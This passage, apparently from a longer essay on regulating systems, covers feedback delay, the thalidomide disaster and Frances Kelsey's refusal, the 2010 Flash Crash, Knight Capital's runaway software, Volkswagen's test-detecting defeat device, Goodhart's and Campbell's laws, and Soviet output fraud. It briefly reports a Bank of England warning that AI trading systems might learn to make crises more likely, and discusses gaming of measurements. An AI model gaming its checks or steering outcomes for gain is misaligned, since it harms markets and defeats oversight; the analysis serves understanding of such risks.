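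An error of 15 feet may not matter, but if the error is the number of people injured each month, feedback can bring the monthly number down to zero while the total never falls. Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) points out that a good long-run result can mean different things. One success in three is good for someone holding lottery tickets, but not for someone facing three murder charges. A regulator has to succeed every time if every disturbance threatens death.

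Anticipation without feedback depends on accurate knowledge of the system. Suppose the cruise control measured the slope and opened the throttle by half a degree for each 1% of grade. That cancels the hill's effect exactly if the engine gives 10 mph per degree. If a worn engine gives only 8, the extra half degree recovers 4 of the 5 mph lost on a 1% grade, and without feedback nothing corrects the rest. Feedback had removed the need for accurate knowledge, but irreversible harm therefore seems to bring that need back.

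### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, companies distributed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, and many women took it for morning sickness. *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy* reports that the drug injured embryos if the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception. The best-known injuries were shortened or missing limbs, but thalidomide also damaged ears, eyes and internal organs.

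Birth usually comes about 266 days after conception, so nearly eight months passed before anyone could see the harm. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* describes the same delay in several countries. In Canada, for example, sales began in April 1961 and no cases appeared before December. Even if a doctor had recognised the first injured baby at once and sales had stopped that day, many more embryos would already have been exposed.

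Doctors recognised thalidomide's harm almost five years after the first affected child was born. In a 1992 lecture reproduced in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz dated that birth to 25 December 1956, before general sales began. William McBride, an Australian doctor, suspected the drug in 1961 after seeing three malformed babies. Lenz suspected it on 11 November 1961 and telephoned Grünenthal five days later. The company withdrew the drug in Germany after ten more days of argument. Lenz thought the withdrawal was largely due to press reports.

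Lenz's clue came from a mother whose hands and feet had tingled and grown weak while she was taking thalidomide. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* describes how he then compared how often the defect occurred in the babies of women who had taken the drug with the rate expected in the general population. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns had malformations of this type, while other malformations had not become more common, which is evidence against better record-keeping as the explanation for the increase. Lenz could link the drug to the defect without knowing how it interfered with limb growth.

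Withdrawal worked in the sense that when the epidemic ended in each country depended on when sales stopped there. But *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of affected children above 10,000, and nobody knows how many pregnancies miscarried. Withdrawal could not restore limbs or protect embryos already exposed to the drug, so affected children could still be born in Germany until the following summer.

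One country could have used feedback from another to anticipate harm. When Grünenthal withdrew the drug, the epidemic in Canada had not yet begun, and the German figures could have been used to predict it. Yet Lenz listed Canada, Belgium, Brazil, Italy and Japan among the countries where sales continued for several months.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. Her supervisors gave her thalidomide as one of her first applications because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. In an oral history published by the FDA, she explains that a drug was then approved automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days. The application from Merrell, the American licensee, included reports from about thirty doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Kelsey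 and her colleagues declared the application incomplete, and did so again when Merrell sent more information.

Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after long use of thalidomide. If a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, she wondered what it might do to a fetus over up to nine months. Doctors had recently found that small babies could not break down a certain antibiotic, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. The company offered to put a warning on the label and pressed for approval before Christmas, its best season for sedatives.

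Kelsey did not predict the epidemic. She recalls that she was not thinking of missing limbs in particular, that her objections were "really on theoretical grounds", and that the news from Germany surprised her. She had only a crude model, in which a drug that harms adults might also harm a fetus, and a rule that the company had to supply the evidence of safety. These were enough to justify refusing the drug, because she did not need to know which harm it would do. Refusal was also easier to defend because doctors already had other sedatives, so the drug's benefit was modest. The same caution about the only treatment for a fatal disease would have been much harder to defend.

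Her refusal kept thalidomide off the American market but not out of the country. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, and told many of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA received the full list of these doctors only in April 1962. It eventually learned of about seventeen affected births in the United States, roughly half of them involving tablets from abroad. Kelsey did not claim the count was complete.

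She also describes how a false belief about exposure misled a German investigator, H. Weicker. He had asked American medical centres whether they were seeing similar malformations, and only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so the low numbers seemed to be evidence that the drug was not the cause. If he had known where the tablets had gone, the same numbers would have been evidence that it was.

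### Prediction without a mechanism

Congress had argued over drug reform for years, but after the thalidomide story broke it quickly passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not objected. Under the amendments and the trial regulations of 1963, a company also had to submit a new drug's chemistry, animal studies and trial plans before giving it to people. It had to report alarming side effects immediately, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent.

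None of this required anyone to explain how a drug works. The central method is the controlled trial, which predicts a drug's effect by comparing groups of patients. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 1,000 patients with an infection receive a new drug, and 50 of the 500 treated patients die, against 100 of the 500 untreated ones. Because chance formed the groups, they should be similar in other respects, so the drug is the likely reason for the difference. A doctor can then expect it to roughly halve deaths among similar patients. The model behind that prediction is little more than a table of how often each outcome followed each treatment.

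The FDA's labelling rules allow for drugs whose mechanism of action is unknown. A label must describe the mechanism if scientists have established one, and must otherwise state that the information is lacking. Lithium, which the FDA approved for mania in 1970, still carries a statement that its mechanism as a mood stabiliser is unknown.

*Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* recounts that Dr. Sheskin reported in 1965 that thalidomide relieved an inflammatory complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998, with compulsory pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could conceive. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it injures embryos until 2010. During those twelve years, American doctors and patients could guard against the harm because they knew who was at risk and when, even though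 nobody could explain its mechanism.

### Small groups first

A trial also exposes people to the drug, and its first participants may be the ones harmed. FDA regulations therefore divide testing into phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Phase II tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase III on several hundred to several thousand.

Testing a drug on progressively larger groups limits the damage because a small trial will probably reveal a common harm before many more people take the drug. If a drug seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if a drug harmed more than 1% of patients, a trial of 300 would reveal at least one case about 95% of the time. If all 300 are unharmed, a further trial of 3,000 should injure no more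 than about 30 people on average, unless the first result was luck. Giving the drug to a million people straight after the trial of 300 could injure 10,000.

The calculation assumes that harm becomes visible before the next group starts taking the drug. If injuries took eight months to appear and the number of users doubled every two months, sixteen times as many people would be taking the drug by the time the first injuries were seen. The rate of expansion should therefore depend on how long the slowest important harm takes to appear, not on how fast a company can recruit patients.

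### What trials miss

Even a large trial can miss a rare effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of finding no cases. Scientific American's *From the Holocaust to Thalidomide* notes that side effects often emerge only after a drug is on the market. Doctors therefore continue to report them after approval, so feedback serves as a backup here too, as in the cow example.

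Some harms take longer to appear than any practical trial can last. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties.

Trials can also miss a harm by studying the wrong population. Even a very large thalidomide trial in men would not have revealed the birth defects. Tests on rodents had suggested that the drug was safe, but *The History of Thalidomide* finds that nobody had given it to pregnant animals before patients used it. Soon after the withdrawal, such tests did show harm to the fetus. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA advised companies to leave most women who could become pregnant out of early trials. Excluding these women protects embryos during the trial but leaves doctors with less evidence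 when women need the drug later.

Choosing what to measure still requires some understanding. Merrell stressed that people could hardly kill themselves with thalidomide, and for most patients this was true. Doses that injured an embryo often did no more than make the mother drowsy. A careful trial that recorded only the mothers' health would have had a favourable result, however many women took part. Somebody had to think of the fetus before a trial could measure the harm, and Kelsey did so from general knowledge of how drugs affect the very young.

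Delaying a useful drug also does irreversible harm. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, two more years of testing mean 2,000 deaths that it could have prevented. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced the supply of new drugs and harmed patients more than they helped them. His estimate depends on which drugs companies would have introduced without the law, which nobody can observe. A regulator also tends to hear more about approving a harmful drug than about holding back a useful one, because families can identify a child whom a drug injured but seldom a patient whom an unapproved drug would have saved.

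### Disturbances that occur only once

Trials depend on thousands of people having the same illness, so that doctors can learn from a few of them what will probably happen to the rest. In his textbook, Ashby considers the opposite case, which he thought uncommon. His example is an observatory preparing for a supernova that its director is unlikely to see twice. The director cannot practise on smaller supernovas, so he has to list in advance where in the sky it might appear, at what hour and with what kind of light, and check that the observatory has a suitable response to each possibility.

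Some effects of a drug arise only when a whole population uses it. Bacterial resistance to an antibiotic depends partly on how many people take it, so a trial of 3,000 patients reveals little about how resistance will spread after approval. Health authorities have to forecast the spread from experience with earlier antibiotics. They can also reserve a new antibiotic for patients whom the older ones no longer help, which slows the spread of resistance even if the forecast is wrong.

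## The Flash Crash of 2010: correction slower than the system

Antibiotic resistance usually spreads over years, so a health authority has time to collect and discuss figures before it acts. Prices on an electronic exchange can collapse within minutes. Whether a regulator can keep up depends on how quickly it responds relative to how quickly errors grow.

### How much delay feedback can tolerate

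Suppose a regulator corrects a deviation *x* in proportion to its size, but works from readings that are τ seconds old:

*x*′(*t*) = −*kx*(*t* − τ)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. Any positive *k* makes the deviation die away if there is no delay, but with a delay of τ it dies away only if *k*τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). At exactly π/2, the deviation swings back and forth forever. The readings are then a quarter of a cycle old, so when the deviation reaches zero, the regulator is still responding to the last peak and pushes the deviation past zero.

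A regulator with slow readings can meet this condition by correcting more gently. That option has a limit if the deviation also grows by itself at a rate *a*:

*x*′(*t*) = *ax*(*t*) − *kx*(*t* − τ)

*k* must be greater than *a*, or the correction will be weaker than the growth. If the deviation changes slowly, the old reading is about *x* − τ*x*′, and substituting that gives (1 − *k*τ)*x*′ = −(*k* − *a*)*x*. The deviation then shrinks only if *k*τ is less than 1, and because *k* is greater than *a*, *a*τ must also be less than 1. The exact analysis gives the same limit on *a*τ.

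A deviation that grows at rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a* seconds, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If the deviation doubles every 10 seconds, the limit is about 14 seconds. The range of *k* that works narrows well before the delay reaches that limit. It runs from *a* to about 3.9*a* with a delay of 5 seconds, but only from *a* to about 1.17*a* with a delay of 13 seconds.

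People need about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple light, which is already too slow to steady the X-29 by hand. An operator who takes a minute to read a screen, phone a colleague and act cannot control a deviation that doubles in less than about 42 seconds. For a committee that takes an hour to convene, the limit is 42 minutes. For one that acts every six weeks, it is about a month, not counting the lag before its decisions take effect, which is long in monetary policy.

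### Recovering lost time with a forecast

A *predictor* lets a regulator tolerate a longer delay. It combines the latest reading with the corrections already on their way, and calculates what the deviation will be when the next correction takes effect. If the forecast is exact, the delay no longer limits stability.

Suppose a regulator estimates that a deviation doubles every 10 seconds, and each correction takes 30 seconds to arrive. A deviation of 1 should grow to 8 in that time, so the regulator orders a correction of 8. If the deviation actually doubles every 9 seconds, it will have reached 10.1, and the correction will leave 2.1, more than twice the original deviation.

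If the regulator waits for each correction to arrive before taking another reading, it makes progress only when its forecast error is smaller than the deviation it first saw. With a 30-second delay, the true doubling time must therefore be between about 9.5 and 10.7 seconds. With a one-minute delay, the regulator has to forecast 64-fold growth, so its estimate of the doubling time can be off by only about 0.4%. With a 5-second delay, any doubling time above about 4 seconds would work.

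The longer the delay, the more accurately the regulator has to model the system, although the model can be built into a device that its users do not understand. Even an exact model cannot forecast a disturbance that arrives after the system is measured, and that disturbance grows until a later correction reaches it.

A regulator that is too slow and has no good model can still act if a person or an automatic rule can stop the system, which also stops the growth. A Chicago exchange had such a rule in 2010.

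### 6 May 2010

The *E-mini* is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

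Share prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

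*High-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the sales program sell faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds, and the value of waiting buy orders fell to $58 million.

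At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The rule that triggered this pause was based only on prices. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, many traders leave *stop orders*, instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The exchange paused trading if a cascade of these orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

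According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the E-mini reopened slightly higher, at 1,056.75, and reached 1,097 within three minutes. The mutual-fund company's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose.

Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that the firms could check whether their data were wrong or whether some disaster had happened that they had not heard about. But so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price then matched with *stub quotes*, token offers that dealers had posted only because they had to quote some price. Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than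 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, which reversed some of the harm.

### Whether the pause ended the crash

The regulators credited the pause with giving traders time to reconsider. CME Group told investigators and legislators much the same, pointing out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the share market, which had no such rule, kept falling. That comparison supports this explanation, but CME Group had an interest in making it, and the price might have turned at 2:45 anyway because it was low enough to attract buyers.

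Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, propose a different cause for the recovery. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, and the data feed began to mark these reports as late. Traders who had withdrawn because the prices made no sense may then have returned. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and do not rule out that the pause was also necessary.

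### The dispute over the cause

The first official findings came out on 18 May, 12 days after the pause, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The regulators' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, followed on 30 September and attributed the crash to the large sale in an already nervous market. Researchers and prosecutors have argued about the cause ever since.

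High-frequency traders were the first suspects. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in an early version of their paper, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later journal version is more guarded. It finds that high-frequency traders traded in much the same pattern as on the three previous days, while the slower *market makers*, who normally buy when others sell, changed theirs. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

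Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* emphasises the links between markets. Traders called *arbitrageurs* normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which connects a large seller to buyers in other markets. If they stop, the seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Menkveld and Yueshen found that prices in different markets diverged just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash.

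In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, with *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see more supply or demand than exists. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's settlement imposed $38 million in sanctions and covered manipulation on at least 12 days over four years, according to MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016). A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other market cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

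His guilty plea is good evidence that he spoofed, but much weaker evidence of how much his spoofing moved the market. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some trading program reacted to his orders. Their analysis supports the regulators' explanation. A failure of arbitrage is also compatible with that explanation, because it would have left the large seller with fewer buyers. The decision to pause trading at 2:45:28 did not depend on any of these disagreements.

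### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had no equivalent rule for its own software. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the exchanges when installing new code. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function sent small orders until it had filled a customer's large one, but a 2005 programming change had disconnected the counter that stopped it.

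When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Over about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The error grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average. This growth was not exponential, but it was still too fast for people who were trying to diagnose the problem. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening, but they couldn't tell where the trades came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. In one attempted repair, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run the old function as well.

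Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Staff did not need to understand the e-mails to disconnect the servers, but Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At their average rate, the faulty trades would have exceeded that limit in about a second. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

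### New halts and new problems

After the Flash Crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own and uniform price limits across markets. The SEC had already approved a trial rule in June 2010 that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That rule acted only after a trade at a bad price, and a single mistaken trade could set it off. In 2013 exchanges began to replace it with *limit up-limit down*, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses the share only if the market stays at the band's edge for 15 seconds.

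The rules for halting the whole market also changed, because the fall on 6 May had been too small to trigger them. Since 2013, trading has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

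The rules for halting individual shares did harm on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened to heavy selling. By the SEC staff's count, exchanges halted 471 shares and funds 1,278 times that day. Many were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a basket of shares. Dealers normally keep such a fund's price in line with its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When the fund or some of its shares stopped trading, dealers could not value the basket or protect themselves against losses, so many withdrew. Some funds briefly traded a fifth or more below the value of the shares they held. The halts were only part of the reason, as many shares also opened late that morning. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that a pause lasts longer if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance.

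On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Because the limits were so close together, investors had a reason to sell after the first halt, before the second could trap them. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, although two days of trading are too few to tell how much of the fall it caused.

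Markets can still lose their buyers quickly. CME Group measured the E-mini orders waiting near the best price between 10:00 and 10:15 a.m. around the American tariff announcement of 2 April 2025. These orders fell by about 27% from one week to the next before the announcement, and by a further 68% by 7 April. The figures do not show whether AI played any part. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that AI trading systems built on similar models might sell together in a crisis. It raised the possibility that such a system could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Both warnings were about future risks rather than observed behaviour. If these warnings prove right, firms' automatic pauses may also coincide more often, as they did in 2010.

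### What a stop rule requires

A stop rule needs a signal that its operators can trust. The Chicago exchange could rely on its own order book, because it ran the market. Trading firms had to judge prices from several data feeds, and many withdrew partly because they doubted the data. The signal also has to arrive early enough. In the example of a deviation that doubles every 10 seconds, a one-minute delay lets it grow to 64 times its original size.

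The other requirement is a safe stopped state. Stopping is a single response to every disturbance, so by premise 1, Ashby's law of requisite variety, it is enough only where the stopped state is acceptable whatever has gone wrong. A five-second pause in the E-mini left traders holding the same contracts as before. An aircraft as unstable as the X-29 has no safe stopped state in flight. Stopping can also protect one participant and endanger the rest. The generators that disconnected in Spain in 2025 protected themselves but harmed the grid, and the firms that stopped trading in 2010 protected their own money but left shares without buyers.

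Somebody also has to set the threshold. Doing this well takes experience of how the market normally moves, but not a theory of why it crashes. The Chicago exchange chose six points. A threshold of one point would have interrupted ordinary trading, and a threshold of a hundred would have triggered the pause much too late.

A stop rule cannot repair the cause of a failure. Disconnecting Knight's servers would have limited the loss, but the old function would have started again as soon as somebody reconnected them. Likewise, a laboratory that pauses an AI system's training still has to find the fault before it resumes. In Chicago, nobody repaired anything during the five-second trading pause, and the market recovered because buyers returned while the large sale was still going on.

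## Volkswagen's emissions tests: indicators shaped by what they measure

Like the Chicago exchange, car regulators had a lot of control over their measurements. They specified the equipment, the fuel and the driving pattern, set the limits, and could refuse to let a model go on sale. Even so, for about seven model years Volkswagen's American diesels passed the test while emitting far more pollution on the road.

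The pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed sequence of speeds called the FTP-75 cycle. The fixed sequence makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software recognised it from signs such as the speed, the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. The legal term for such software is *defeat device*.

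### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the work. It hired West Virginia University to do the study, which instead exposed the software. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

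For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, though not every car on every route. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The average results, in the same unit, were as follows.

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
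| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego | 1.48 | 0.68 | – |
| San Francisco | – | 0.82 | 0.05 |

According to the report's summary, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and car B 5 to 20 times. Car C stayed around the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times as much. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), an article from the university's news service, WVU Today, later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

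The engineers had ruled out several innocent explanations. When they ran car B on the rollers, the portable analyser read 0.015 and the laboratory instruments 0.018, so the analyser was not reading too high. None of the cars had stored a fault code. The road tests also started with warm engines, when exhaust cleaning works best. The report suggests that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be injecting less of the urea solution that breaks down NOx in order to conserve it. It treats the low laboratory readings as further confirmation that both cars were "operating as intended", which was true in the sense that Volkswagen had designed them to behave this way.

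### From a discrepancy to a cause

Comparing two readings of the same quantity was enough to reveal the discrepancy, but explaining it took nearly sixteen months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and gave notice of a voluntary recall in December 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested recalled cars and found that they still emitted too much. CARB and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015, by Thiruvengadam's timeline, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that they had used a defeat device.

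The EPA's notice of violation followed on 18 September. It covered 2.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 and alleged emissions of up to 40 times the limit. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced a parallel Californian investigation. In November the EPA issued a second notice about larger engines. The EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) reports that company officials then told the agency the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels from model year 2009 onwards.

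The regulators had stopped the sale of new cars without knowing what the software did. As in Frances Kelsey's review of thalidomide, the company had to supply the explanation, and the regulators could refuse approval if it was poor. Outside researchers published their analyses of the engine software only after the admission. Repairing the cars already on the road was harder, because somebody had to find out what the software did and then change it without making the cars undriveable.

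### What pressure on a reading buys

The worker who held a thermometer under a cold tap had turned it into an *endogenous sensor*, an indicator whose reading the regulated system can change without changing the quantity it is meant to show. An ordinary faulty thermometer might read two degrees too high whatever the limit is, but an endogenous sensor's error depends on the limit and on how hard it is to change the reading.

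Suppose a car's test reading is its true cleaning score plus any points the maker adds to the reading alone. The car has a true score of 40 and needs a reading of 100. Raising the true score by *x* points costs *x*², and raising only the reading by *y* points costs 2*y*². The maker spends least when one more point costs the same either way, which happens at *x* = 40 and *y* = 20. The requirement therefore doubles the car's true score to 80, although the reading overstates it by 20 points.

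Software has a fixed cost, because once engineers have written it, it can add any number of points. Suppose it costs 5,000, including the risk of a fine. With the limit at 100, honest improvement costs 60², or 3,600, so the maker improves the car and its true score is 100. If the regulator raises the limit to 130, honest improvement costs 90², or 8,100. The maker then buys the software instead, and the stricter limit results in a dirtier car, with a true score of 40.

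Volkswagen described a similar choice when it pleaded guilty in 2017. Its staff had concluded that they could not design a diesel that both met the stricter American limit and attracted enough buyers. But car C had to pass the same kind of test, and its emissions were close to the limit on most roads, so pressure to pass a test can also lead to real improvement.

A reading can be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. Random errors, or *noise*, average out over repeated tests. *Selection* is harder to spot. Suppose a maker tests ten prototypes that all have a true score of 90, with a typical error of 10 points, and submits the one with the highest reading. That reading will be about 105 on average, above a pass mark of 100, although nobody falsified a measurement. Testing the chosen car again would give 90 on average. Errors caused by deliberate manipulation, by contrast, persist however often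 the same test is repeated. Cars A and B had passed the FTP-75 cycle on average over two and three runs, and the regulators would have learned little from a hundred more, so they had to change the test conditions.

### Goodhart, Campbell and performative prediction

Two social scientists stated the general problem in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about attempts to control the money supply, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is *Goodhart's law*. It does not require deceit, since banks and their customers may simply change what they do when the rules change. (The Lucas critique makes a related point about economic forecasts.)

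*Campbell's law*, stated by the American psychologist Donald Campbell in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. One of his examples was a campaign against crime in Washington, where police improved the figures by recording offences as less serious than they were.

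In these examples, the reading diverges from the quantity it is meant to measure. A prediction can also change the quantity itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*.

Their worked example, which uses a biased coin, can be adapted to the bank. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50%, and each further point in the prediction raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. The bank predicts 70% and observes 75%. It retrains its model, predicts 75% and observes 76.25%. With further retraining, both numbers settle at about 76.7%, where the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*.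 The model would look well calibrated in the bank's records, although its predictions made the default rate nearly seven points higher than it would have been if the bank had predicted 50%.

A stable prediction does not always have the smallest possible error. If the bank predicted 90%, the true default rate would be 80%. The prediction would be ten points too high, but its average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. A bank that knew how its predictions affected borrowers and cared only about accuracy would therefore drive more of them into default.

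Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is suitably curved and small changes in the model cause small enough changes in people's behaviour. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves convergence even when the model's influence is strong, if the data also contain a stable signal and the training method is suitably restrained. Neither result implies that the point where retraining settles is good for the borrowers.

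The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that work on performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what people want. The car maker's response changes abruptly between limits of 110 and 111. At 110, the maker pays the 4,900 that honest improvement costs. At 111, the cost rises to 5,041 and the maker no longer pays it, so the true score drops from 110 to 40.

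### False output reports in the Soviet Union

Soviet planners steered the economy largely by reports from people whose pay depended on what they reported. Harrison explains in *Forging Success* (2010) that missing a monthly plan by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus of 20% to 50% of basic salary. Some managers covered the shortfall by reporting fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

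Harrison studied records of 59 trials and 88 proven cases from Communist Party investigations between 1943 and 1962. Where the records allow a comparison, the fraud averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases. These averages cover only frauds that were detected and recorded, so they are not an estimate for the whole economy. Interviews with former Soviet officials suggest that small exaggerations were much more common.

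In 1960 officials in Ovruch, in Ukraine, were short of potatoes. They gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons that the farms were to deliver in spring, and the state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought back" the missing tons at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper the farms had met their plan and the state buyer had sold its potatoes at a profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine had gone without the food. The false figure had damaged the farming it was supposed to monitor, as Campbell's law would predict.

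A buyer is normally an independent check on a seller, because a factory that receives 70 tons of steel instead of 100 will notice. According to Harrison (2016), sellers who committed *pripiski* (plan fraud) therefore had to involve their buyers. A second measurement adds nothing if the person who makes it gains from the same false result.

The economist Alec Nove hoped Western analysts could still trust Soviet growth rates, assuming managers cheated by about the same amount every year. If reports always overstate output by 5%, real growth of 3% still appears as 3%. But if the overstatement rises from 5% to 8% in a year, 3% growth appears as 5.9%. The party's cases came in waves, which Harrison takes as evidence that the amount of cheating varied.

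### Whether a system could outwit every check

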